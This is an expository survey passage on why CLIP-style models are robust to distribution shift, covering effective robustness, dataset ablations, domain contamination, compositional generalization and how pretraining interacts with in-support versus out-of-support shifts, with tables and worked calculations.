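A stronger pretrained network doesn't necessarily make these methods work better. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 88.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for AFR with a CLIP ConvNeXt, slightly below the 90.4% AFR reached with a ResNet-50. The paper's own method, which makes the representation insensitive to the background, did better, and its accuracy barely changed when the background matched the bird in every training image. Reweighting can't help in that case because there are no mismatched images to upweight.

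## Why CLIP models hold up under distribution shift

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one known spurious feature. A classifier trained on ordinary photos may rely on many spurious features that nobody has identified, so researchers test it on images from a different source and measure how much accuracy it loses. CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on captioned images, lost much less accuracy than earlier models, possibly because its pretraining had made core features easier to use.

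### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy on shifted images alone is a poor measure of robustness, because a better classifier usually does better on both original and shifted images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Among the standard models, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, almost perfectly (r² = 1.00). Every model did worse on the new images, but the size of the drop followed a linear trend.

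*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar lines for CIFAR-10, satellite images and wildlife photographs, using more than 3,000 models. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as deep networks. Changing the length of training, the regularization or the number of training images moved a model along the line but not off it. One exception was tissue images from a new hospital, on which models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

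Miller and colleagues give a simple model of how a line can arise. Suppose two classes form round Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Now suppose the shift multiplies μ by α, adds a vector of fixed length in a random direction, and multiplies σ by γ. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the added vector barely matters. This leaves

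Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy).

The slope α/γ doesn't depend on θ, so all the classifiers lie on one line. This holds only if the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. Pretraining data may contain information about the shift, in which case a pretrained model can lie above the line.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is a model's height above the line. Taori and colleagues fit a baseline β to the standard models and define

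ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_in(f)).

The fit is a straight line after a logit transformation, so β(x) = expit(w·logit(x) + b). Here logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), and expit is its inverse.

For ImageNetV2, w = 0.91 and b = −0.48 roughly reproduce the published accuracies. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, and logit(0.762) is 1.16. Multiplying by 0.91 and subtracting 0.48 gives 0.58, and expit(0.58) gives a predicted accuracy of 64%. CLIP scored about 70% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness was about 6 points. A ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy had an effective robustness of 0.08 points.

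A model with a lower ρ can still be more accurate on shifted data. Noisy Student, a large network trained with 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet and about 81% on ImageNetV2. It beat CLIP on both, yet its effective robustness was only 1.1 points.

A model can even gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. If a model on the line, with 76.2% standard accuracy and 64.1% shifted accuracy, guessed at random on half the images, its accuracies would fall to about 38.1% and 32.1%. The baseline shifted accuracy for a model with 38.1% standard accuracy is 28.5%, so ρ would rise from 0 to 3.6 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes, which would be −32 points here.

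### The ImageNet test sets and the puzzle of 2021

Five shifted test sets are standard in this work:

- **ImageNetV2** is a new set of photographs collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** contains black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- **ImageNet-R** contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes.
- **ObjectNet** shows everyday objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
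- **ImageNet-A** contains photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

Models' accuracies on ImageNet and ImageNet-A don't fall along a single line. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 used to select ImageNet-A's images score close to chance on it, while among stronger models, accuracy on it rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy. Researchers therefore often leave it out of averages.

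Before CLIP, little had helped on natural shifts like these. Taori and colleagues found that techniques for resisting blur, noise or adversarial changes mostly did not raise ρ on newly collected photographs. Training on larger and more varied datasets sometimes helped, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were at most about 2 points. One network trained on 300 million images had a ρ of −0.23. In 2021, CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lost about 12.

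In its post announcing CLIP, OpenAI suggested that ordinary models "cheat" by optimizing for the benchmark, which zero-shot CLIP never trains on. To test this, its researchers fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's representation using ImageNet labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted datasets did not improve. Miller and colleagues found a similar effect in ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images with no CIFAR-10 training. These models lay above the line relating standard to shifted accuracy for CIFAR-10 models, and CLIP was closer to the line than they were. Avoiding training on the benchmark therefore seems to explain some of CLIP's advantage, but it doesn't explain what in CLIP's training made its representation so useful on sketches and unusual viewpoints.

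### Testing five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of five of these differences.

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Different numbers of images from the same source |
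| Language during training | The same images with captions or with class labels |
| Training distribution | Images from ImageNet or from a broader collection |
| Language at test time | The same CLIP model with different prompts |
| Contrastive loss | Contrastive or ordinary training on ImageNet |

To rule out training set size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments by Taori and colleagues, who had trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet. Using less data lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. This is the weakest step in the process of elimination, because those training sets were all smaller than ImageNet, while CLIP's was about 300 times larger. Taori and colleagues warn that size may start to matter only above some threshold.

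To test whether language during training makes CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues needed images with both natural captions and reliable class labels. No suitable dataset existed, so they built one, ImageNet-Captions, from ImageNet, much of which came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. An older ImageNet release listed the web address of every image, so they could retrieve the original titles, descriptions and tags. After they removed profanity and images outside the standard training set, 463,622 images remained. For 94% of these, the text contains the name of the correct class.

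They then trained a ResNet-50 CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the images and labels. The classifier made 90 passes through the data and CLIP made 32. On ImageNet, the classifier reached 48.7% accuracy and CLIP reached 31.5%. To make the comparison fair, they also trained classifiers on fewer images, which brought their accuracy close to CLIP's. The table gives accuracy in percent.

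| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| CLIP, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

CLIP scores about 2 points higher on ObjectNet than predicted from its ImageNet accuracy, but about 1 point lower than predicted on each of the other three test sets. If captions made a model more robust, CLIP should clearly exceed these predictions.

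These captions might have been too few to train the text network well, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already been trained on 400 million captions. They kept that network frozen. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

To test the role of the training distribution, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on it lie above the ImageNet line. To see whether the images alone could produce this effect, they first trained a network with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that uses no text.

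They still needed class labels to turn this network into a classifier, so they searched each title and description for ImageNet class names and kept an image only if exactly one class matched. The resulting dataset, YFCC-Classification, has 1.7 million images, 11% of the original set. Its labels are crude and very uneven, with one image in one class and 280,351 in another. The network fine-tuned on them scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under distribution shift. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, even though the fine-tuned network had no language model.

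In an earlier version of the experiment, a network trained on the matched labels reached 32.1% accuracy on ImageNet after self-supervised pretraining with SimCLR, but only 5.7% when trained from random weights. At 5.7%, comparing the network's robustness with CLIP's would tell us little, so this experiment can't show whether the same images would make a network robust without pretraining.

**Language at test time.** A zero-shot classifier depends on the wording of its prompts. Fang and colleagues tested a trained CLIP model with more than a hundred prompt variations, using OpenAI's templates, bare class names, random surrounding words and different synonyms. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect, as in the calculation above.

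**The contrastive loss.** Several self-supervised methods with objectives similar to CLIP's matching of pairs, including SimCLR, had little or no effective robustness after training on ImageNet. This also strengthens the YFCC result, because SimCLR itself is unlikely to have been responsible for it. MAE, which isn't contrastive, did somewhat better but was still much less robust than CLIP. Fang and colleagues leave the reason open.

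"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" (Fang et al., 2022) concludes that the training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let engineers train on varied images from the web without labelling them by hand. The training distribution includes the subjects, styles and sources of the images, and later work has tried to separate their effects.

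### The low accuracy of the controlled models

OpenAI's best CLIP model scored 76% on ImageNet, but most models in the key comparisons scored between 30% and 50%. Language might help only once a model is good enough to use it.

In their one high-accuracy result, Fang and colleagues trained CLIP on all of ImageNet with captions of the form "A photo of a {label}". The model reached 76.6% accuracy but behaved like an ordinary ImageNet classifier under distribution shift. This shows that CLIP's loss and text network don't produce robustness by themselves, even in an accurate model. It doesn't settle whether natural captions contribute to robustness, because the templates contain no information beyond the class name.

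Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) address the objection more directly in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*. They agree that trends among weak models may not hold for strong ones, so they reduced the task to 100 ImageNet classes, which let models reach high accuracy with much less data. They collected images with both labels and captions from four sources. A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary labels on 2.4 million of these images was about as accurate and robust as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million. When they trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same data, the classifiers were more robust once the training set was large enough.

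This is good evidence that a strong model can be robust without learning from captions. It is weaker evidence about how much data a model needs to be robust, because the ResNet-50 trained on images chosen for the 100 test classes, while CLIP's images covered a much wider range of subjects. Feuer and colleagues also measured average accuracy under shift instead of effective robustness, though this matters less because the models had similar base accuracies.

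### Is ImageNet the right baseline?

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) objects that ImageNet accuracy is in-distribution for an ImageNet model, but not for a CLIP model trained on other images. This puts CLIP at a disadvantage on ImageNet, which lowers its predicted accuracy under shift and makes it appear more robust.

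They tested this by making a second in-distribution test set from YFCC images. When they used it in place of ImageNet, the comparison on ImageNetV2 reversed, and ImageNet models now looked more robust than CLIP models trained on YFCC. They then fitted a baseline that uses both accuracies:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b).

When ImageNet was the only baseline, CLIP models trained on YFCC had an average effective robustness of 2.59 points, and those trained on LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, averaged 5.96. When the baseline used two test sets, the averages fell to 0.77 and 0.00. The two-set baseline also predicted accuracy much better. For models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, R² on ImageNet-R rose from 0.216 to 0.982.

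Shi and colleagues agree that the data explain the apparent gains, but their result means that CLIP models may do well on drawings because drawings are less unfamiliar to them, rather than because the models cope better with unfamiliar images in general. Their method needs a test set from each model's training distribution, so they couldn't apply it to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data are private. A new baseline also doesn't change raw accuracy, so someone who needs to classify sketches still benefits from a model that is better at them.

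CLIP's advantage is also narrower than results on the five test sets suggest. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the advantage appears mostly under natural shifts, and that CLIP generally did no better than standard models on the benchmark's other tests.

### Effective robustness and spurious features

These experiments make it likely that pretraining images, more than captions or the loss, determine how well CLIP transfers to the ImageNet test sets. That fits the idea that pretraining data shape which features are easy for a later learner to use. But none of the experiments measured how prominent or extractable any feature was, so they don't show that core features are the simple ones in CLIP's representations. Zero-shot results are also weak evidence about simplicity bias, because they don't involve training a classifier on labelled examples.

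Effective robustness also does not measure reliance on spurious features. Suppose a classifier recognizes camels partly by the sand around them. ImageNetV2 imitates ImageNet's collection process, so most of its camels are probably on sand too, and the classifier will lose little accuracy by using the background. ObjectNet varies the backgrounds, but it also varies rotation and viewpoint, so a drop in accuracy could have several causes. Average accuracy can also hide complete failure on a rare combination of object and background, as it does on Waterbirds.

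ρ is also limited by its baseline. A ρ of zero means only that a model does as well under distribution shift as ImageNet models with the same standard test accuracy, and those models rely on backgrounds and textures themselves. CLIP may also have learned shortcuts from web images that tests designed around ImageNet models don't expose. CounterAnimal, a later set of animal photographs, is used to test for such shortcuts by comparing accuracy on common and unusual backgrounds.

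When a shift breaks a strong spurious correlation, models' in-distribution and shifted accuracies may not fall on a line, which leaves no baseline for measuring robustness. The Gaussian model above assumes that the shift is in a random direction, almost perpendicular to every classifier's weights. A broken shortcut changes the data along a direction that some classifiers use heavily and others don't, so models with equal in-distribution accuracy can lose very different amounts. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse under shift. They report that the reversal can also happen when spurious features overshadow a more complex core feature.

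## What makes pretraining data diverse enough

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training distribution, which they call more diverse than ImageNet. "More diverse" could mean the images come from many websites, show many classes, vary widely within each class, or include many styles, such as sketches and paintings.

Diversity could also help for two reasons. Varied images may break spurious correlations, so that a network can no longer rely on sand to recognize a camel. Or a varied training set may simply contain images like those in the test sets. Removing those images from the training set should eliminate the benefit if it comes from this overlap, but diverse data should still help if it works by breaking correlations.

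### Mixing web sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six sources of captioned images, including Flickr (the YFCC dataset), general web pages (LAION), Reddit, Shutterstock and Wikipedia. Most training sets had 15 million images or fewer. No source was best on every distribution shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy.

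When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, its effective robustness fell between those of models trained on each source alone, rather than exceeding both. Using all 30 million images gave the same effective robustness, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, had the same effect as mixing the data.

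They explain this with a linear model much like the Gaussian one described earlier. Each dataset has a direction θ that separates its two classes, and a classifier learns its training set's direction plus some noise. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the directions for the original and shifted test sets, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ their signal-to-noise ratios. After the Φ⁻¹ transformation, the line relating the two accuracies has slope

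ρ₂ · cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁ · cos(θ₁, θ)).

Training on a mixture averages the sources' directions, so in this model a mixture's slope always lies between the slopes of its sources. Suppose ρ₁ = ρ₂ and all directions have length 1. To use invented numbers, a source that aligns 0.8 with ImageNet and 0.4 with sketches has a slope of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A source that aligns 0.6 with ImageNet and 0.48 with sketches has a slope of 0.48/0.6, or 0.8. An equal mixture of the two has a slope of 0.44/0.70, or about 0.63.

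A mixture can still be a sensible choice when you don't know which shift to expect, because it does better than the worse source on each one. But it didn't beat both sources, which suggests that mixing them didn't cancel out their separate spurious correlations.

### Varying one property at a time

Those models classified images zero-shot, whereas Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured robustness after fine-tuning in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They used iWildCam, which has about 130,000 training photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras. In-distribution test images come from the same cameras on other days, and out-of-distribution ones from different cameras. ImageNet pretraining greatly improves effective robustness on this task, so the researchers changed the pretraining data to find out why.

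| Property | Comparison | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Subsets of ImageNet or iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) | Rose with quantity; 25,000 images clearly helped, 5,000 barely did |
| Number of labels | ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into as few as 5 | Slightly lower with 232 labels, lower again with 17; even 5 beat no pretraining |
| Type of class | 600 classes of objects or 400 classes of animals | Same |
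| Classes or images per class | Four times as many of either, with 60,000 images in total | Same |
| Variety within a class | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each broad class | Same |
| Source | ImageNet, iNaturalist or computer-generated fractals | Same for ImageNet and iNaturalist; lower for fractals, but better than no pretraining |

Pretraining on too few images leaves a network close to one trained from scratch. This is consistent with the finding by Taori and colleagues that training on less of ImageNet leaves effective robustness unchanged, because they did not transfer their networks to a second task. But the benefit of more pretraining images levels off. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's CLIP models, pretrained on 400 million images, ended up on the same line as ImageNet models.

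Coverage doesn't easily explain the result for objects and animals. Pictures of furniture and vehicles don't resemble animals in front of a fixed camera, and only 1.1% of the ImageNet images in a multi-label check contained both an object class and an animal class. Pretraining may have made general visual features easier to use, so that the network relied less on each camera's background, but Ramanujan and colleagues didn't test which features it used. They also warn that the result may not hold for other tasks. On satellite images, for example, pretraining doesn't produce a separate, more robust line.

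Feuer and colleagues found that the data source had a much larger effect. Besides their comparison with CLIP, they trained ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers on different combinations of data and tested them on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column shows average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

| Training data | Approximate images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
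|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs of the 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| The same, plus LAION images | 480,000 | 90.1% | 57.0% |
| All of ImageNet | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| Four sources combined | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| Four sources, with more YFCC images | 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet and the larger ImageNet-21k | 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |

With 1.2 million images, the four-source model beat the ImageNet model by 15 points under distribution shift, even though its standard accuracy was about 5 points lower. Ten times as much ImageNet-style data closed little of that gap. This is compatible with the dilution that Nguyen and colleagues found, since a mixture can beat ImageNet without beating its own best source. However, two of the four test sets consist of sketches, paintings and other renditions, and LAION contains many such images, so the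 added sources may have helped because they covered the test styles.

### Removing images that resemble the test sets

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility on LAION. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Similarity also predicted accuracy. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a copy in the training set, but only 35% of those that had no similar image there.

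Removing only exact copies would have left many close matches, so the researchers used a stricter rule. They first added ImageNet's training images to about 200 million LAION images. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, measuring similarity by the angle between CLIP representations. They then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that ImageNet image was. The remaining training set was no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is.

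Deleting 8.3 million images this way lowered a retrained CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would score about 14%, so CLIP kept roughly 31 points of its 36-point advantage. Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 72.9% to 69.5% after a similar deletion, and accuracy on ObjectNet hardly changed (44.0% to 43.7%).

This rules out close matches as the main explanation, but not familiarity with the style. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the rule removed similar sketches of dogs but left most sketches of other subjects, such as cats and cars.

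### Training on photographs alone

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), the same group filtered training images by style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the image kept fine texture. They then trained classifiers on most of these labels and, at 98% precision, identified 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. At least 6.4% of the images in the earlier, pruned training set were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet.

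Researchers trained CLIP models on three sets of 57 million images and tested them on standard test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

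Without renditions in the training set, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions restored it and barely reduced accuracy elsewhere, so the drop didn't come from another effect of the filtering. The relative drop was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests adding more photographs wouldn't fix it.

Natural images helped somewhat. Models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions in their training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But most of CLIP's apparent ability to handle a new style came from having trained on that style, a problem the researchers call domain contamination.

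CLIP kept its advantage on other photographs. The model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as models trained on ordinary LAION data. This result is more relevant to spurious features, because ObjectNet varies an object's background and viewpoint rather than its style. But web photographs may cover unusual backgrounds and viewpoints better than ImageNet does, and the filter didn't remove those photographs.

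### Adding a second baseline

Whether there was any advantage on photographs depends on the baseline. Those comparisons used ImageNet as the only in-distribution test set, a practice that Shi and colleagues criticize. The table shows how the average effective robustness of their LAION models changes, in percentage points, when a test set drawn from LAION is added to the ImageNet baseline.

| Shifted test set | ImageNet baseline | ImageNet and LAION baseline |
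|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |

The large gains on renditions disappear. The LAION test set probably contains renditions too, so adjusting for accuracy on it would remove much of the benefit of training on them. Part of the gain on ObjectNet remains, but ImageNet models also score 1.1 points above the new baseline there, so the remaining gain is weak evidence that LAION models handle new backgrounds better. For publicly released LAION models that Shi and colleagues hadn't used to fit the baseline, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

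### New combinations of class and style

A network might recognize a sketch of a dog without having seen one in training, by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of cats. This ability is called compositional generalization. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested it in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training on photographs of every class plus images in other styles. They kept the total number of training images similar and always tested on sketches of the same held-out classes, with other classes also among the possible answers.

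| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of some of the other possible answers | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, plus sketches of some of the other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, plus sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
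| Four other styles, plus sketches that included the held-out classes | 44.3% |

The four other styles were clip art, infographics, paintings and quick line drawings. Without any added sketches, they closed about two fifths of the gap between 19.5% and 44.3%. This is generalization to a new style, although some of the four styles look a lot like sketches, and some helped more than others.

Adding sketches of some of the possible answers didn't help. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the network learned to use style as a spurious feature, a shortcut that assigned any sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. Adding sketches of classes that weren't possible answers avoided this problem, because the shortcut no longer favoured a wrong answer on the test. These sketches came from a different dataset, so the shortcut may not explain the whole difference.

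Even with many styles in the training set, a model failed to generalize to quick line drawings of new classes. It classified 50.7% of the drawings correctly for classes it had seen drawn this way, but only 1.7% for classes it had not. Removing the style's name from the captions brought the drawings' final representations closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes was still only 0.7%. Earlier in the network, the neurons that processed these drawings overlapped less with those used for other styles. The model had apparently learned to recognize the drawings without connecting them to what it had learned from photographs.

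Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same kinds of mixture. The classifiers improved with more styles too, but remained less robust than CLIP, possibly because captions carry more information than labels. This conflicts with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions add little or nothing.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that training on a wider variety of concepts and combinations improved generalization to new combinations, while adding data without adding variety did not. As training covered more combinations, networks began to represent an image as a sum of separate parts, such as one vector for its class and another for its style. The two-number bird representation in the earlier worked example has this structure, which lets a linear head use the bird and ignore the background. Uselis and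 colleagues prove that this structure allows perfect generalization from a few combinations. CLIP and DINO performed above chance on new combinations but far from perfectly, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

Evidence from ordinary web images is more favourable to CLIP. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on images whose combination of objects never occurred in the pretraining data. They could accurately predict its performance from how often each object had appeared individually. Objects in a scene may be easier to recombine than a class and a style, since each object usually occupies its own part of the image.

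### Coverage and broken correlations

Covering the test domain and breaking spurious correlations are overlapping explanations. Adding sketches of every class does both, because the network learns what sketches look like and the style no longer predicts the class. Coverage explains most of CLIP's advantage on renditions, but the failed sketch experiment suggests that coverage helps little when the style predicts the wrong answer.

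For changes within photographs, broken correlations are a plausible explanation, but the main evidence is indirect, namely that pretraining on objects helps models recognize animals. A more direct test would keep the same objects and backgrounds in the pretraining data and vary only how often they appear together. For existing models, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) studies coverage with less compute by using an unlearning method to make CLIP forget selected domains before testing it on them.

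## Which failures pretraining can and cannot repair

Varied pretraining data can keep a network from learning some spurious correlations. The fine-tuning data may contain others, and Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining mostly doesn't protect a network against those. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to kinds of input missing from the fine-tuning data, but doesn't correct biases within that data.

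### In-support and out-of-support shifts

A distribution shift is in-support if every test input could reasonably have appeared in the training data, so that only the frequencies change. Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and the test set reverses these proportions. A classifier that relies on whether the animal is indoors or outdoors will do badly, even though its training data included outdoor cats and indoor dogs. A shift is out-of-support if some test inputs could not have appeared in training, as when all the training photographs were taken during the day and the test photographs at night.

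The shifts in Waterbirds and CelebA are in-support because all four groups appear in the training data. Raising the spurious correlation between bird and background in Waterbirds from 95% to 100% would make the shift out-of-support, because no training image would then show a waterbird on land.

### The initialization theorem

The argument for the rule starts from logistic regression, where a model with weights w minimizes Σ log(1 + exp(−y·(w·x))) over the training examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues assume that the training inputs lie in a subspace W, which means that there are directions in which every training input is zero. They also assume that the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent from initial weights w₀, with a suitable step size, then converges to

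ŵ = w* + (the component of w₀ perpendicular to W),

where w* lies in W and depends only on the training data.

This holds because each example's gradient is its input x multiplied by a number, so every training step is a weighted sum of training inputs and lies in W. Training therefore never changes the component of the weights perpendicular to W. Within W, the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and gradient descent reaches that point from any starting point.

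For example, let x₁ be a cue found in photographs and x₂ a cue found only in sketches. Every training example is a photograph, so x₂ is always 0. Suppose x₁ is +1 or −1 and matches the label 75% of the time. The best weight on x₁ is ln 3, or about 1.10, and the weight on x₂ stays at its initial value.

| Initial weights | Final weights | Output for a photograph (1, 0) | Output for a sketch (0, 1) |
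|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.10, 0) | 1.10 | 0 |
| (5, 2) | (1.10, 2) | 1.10 | 2 |
| (5, −2) | (1.10, −2) | 1.10 | −2 |

All three models treat photographs identically. On sketches, the first has no preference, the second follows the cue and the third predicts the opposite of what the cue indicates, so starting from pretrained weights can hurt as well as help. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a real case from Salman and colleagues. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, was highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 mostly ignored them.

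The theorem matches the rule less closely than it appears to. It distinguishes inputs inside W from inputs outside it, but W contains every weighted sum of the training inputs, including many that could never have appeared in training. Under the theorem, the initial weights have no influence on those inputs, even though the shift is out-of-support. The theorem also requires the loss to have a minimum, which excludes training data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly. The case for the rule therefore depends mainly on experiments.

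### Tests on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained 78 models from scratch on ImageNet and fitted the usual line relating accuracy on standard test data to accuracy on shifted data. They then took 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet and measured each one's effective robustness, which is its height above this line. On ImageNetV2, no model's effective robustness exceeded 1.80 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion captioned images. On ImageNet-Sketch, some of the same models were well above the line.

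These two test sets differ in many ways, so the researchers also built four simpler shifts by altering ImageNet.

| Shift | Type | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | In-support | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint |
| Label shift | In-support | 500 of the classes supply 20% of images | The same classes supply 80% |
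| Unseen tint | Out-of-support | No tint | Random tint |
| Flip | Out-of-support | Upright | Upside down |

They fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained vision transformer on each training set. Effective robustness was close to zero on both in-support shifts and substantial on both out-of-support shifts. Fitting the last layer before fine-tuning the rest, or starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, did not change the in-support result. The baseline is narrower than before because it comes from a single network measured at different points in training.

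Natural test sets usually mix familiar and unfamiliar images. To separate them, the researchers trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from images in the shifted set. By Bayes' rule, its output gives an estimate of how much likelier an image x is under one distribution than under the other:

p_ImageNet(x) / p_shifted(x) = [P(ImageNet | x) / P(shifted | x)] · [n_shifted / n_ImageNet],

where the n's are the numbers of images from each source. They counted an image as in-support if this ratio was at least 0.2.

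| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

For the sketches and renditions, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on out-of-support images than on in-support ones. The difference shrank but remained large after the researchers reweighted the out-of-support images to match the in-support ones in difficulty. The estimate for in-support sketches is rough because there were only 162 of them.

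The ImageNetV2 result is harder to interpret, because pretraining helped little on either part. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNetV2 looks so much like ImageNet that models rarely fail there because they can't extrapolate, and that its images may be harder. But their classifier marked 81% of those images as out-of-support, possibly because it picked up traces of each image's source that are irrelevant to recognizing the object. A classifier's ability to tell two datasets apart is evidently a poor guide to whether pretraining will help.

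### Debiasing with 64 images

If the rule is right, pretraining and debiasing should correct different mistakes. The FMOW satellite dataset can test this, because its test images come from later years than its training images and models do worse on regions with little training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that CLIP pretraining and DFR, a debiasing method, each gave some effective robustness, and that the two together gave more than either alone. The images that pretraining corrected had little overlap with those DFR corrected.

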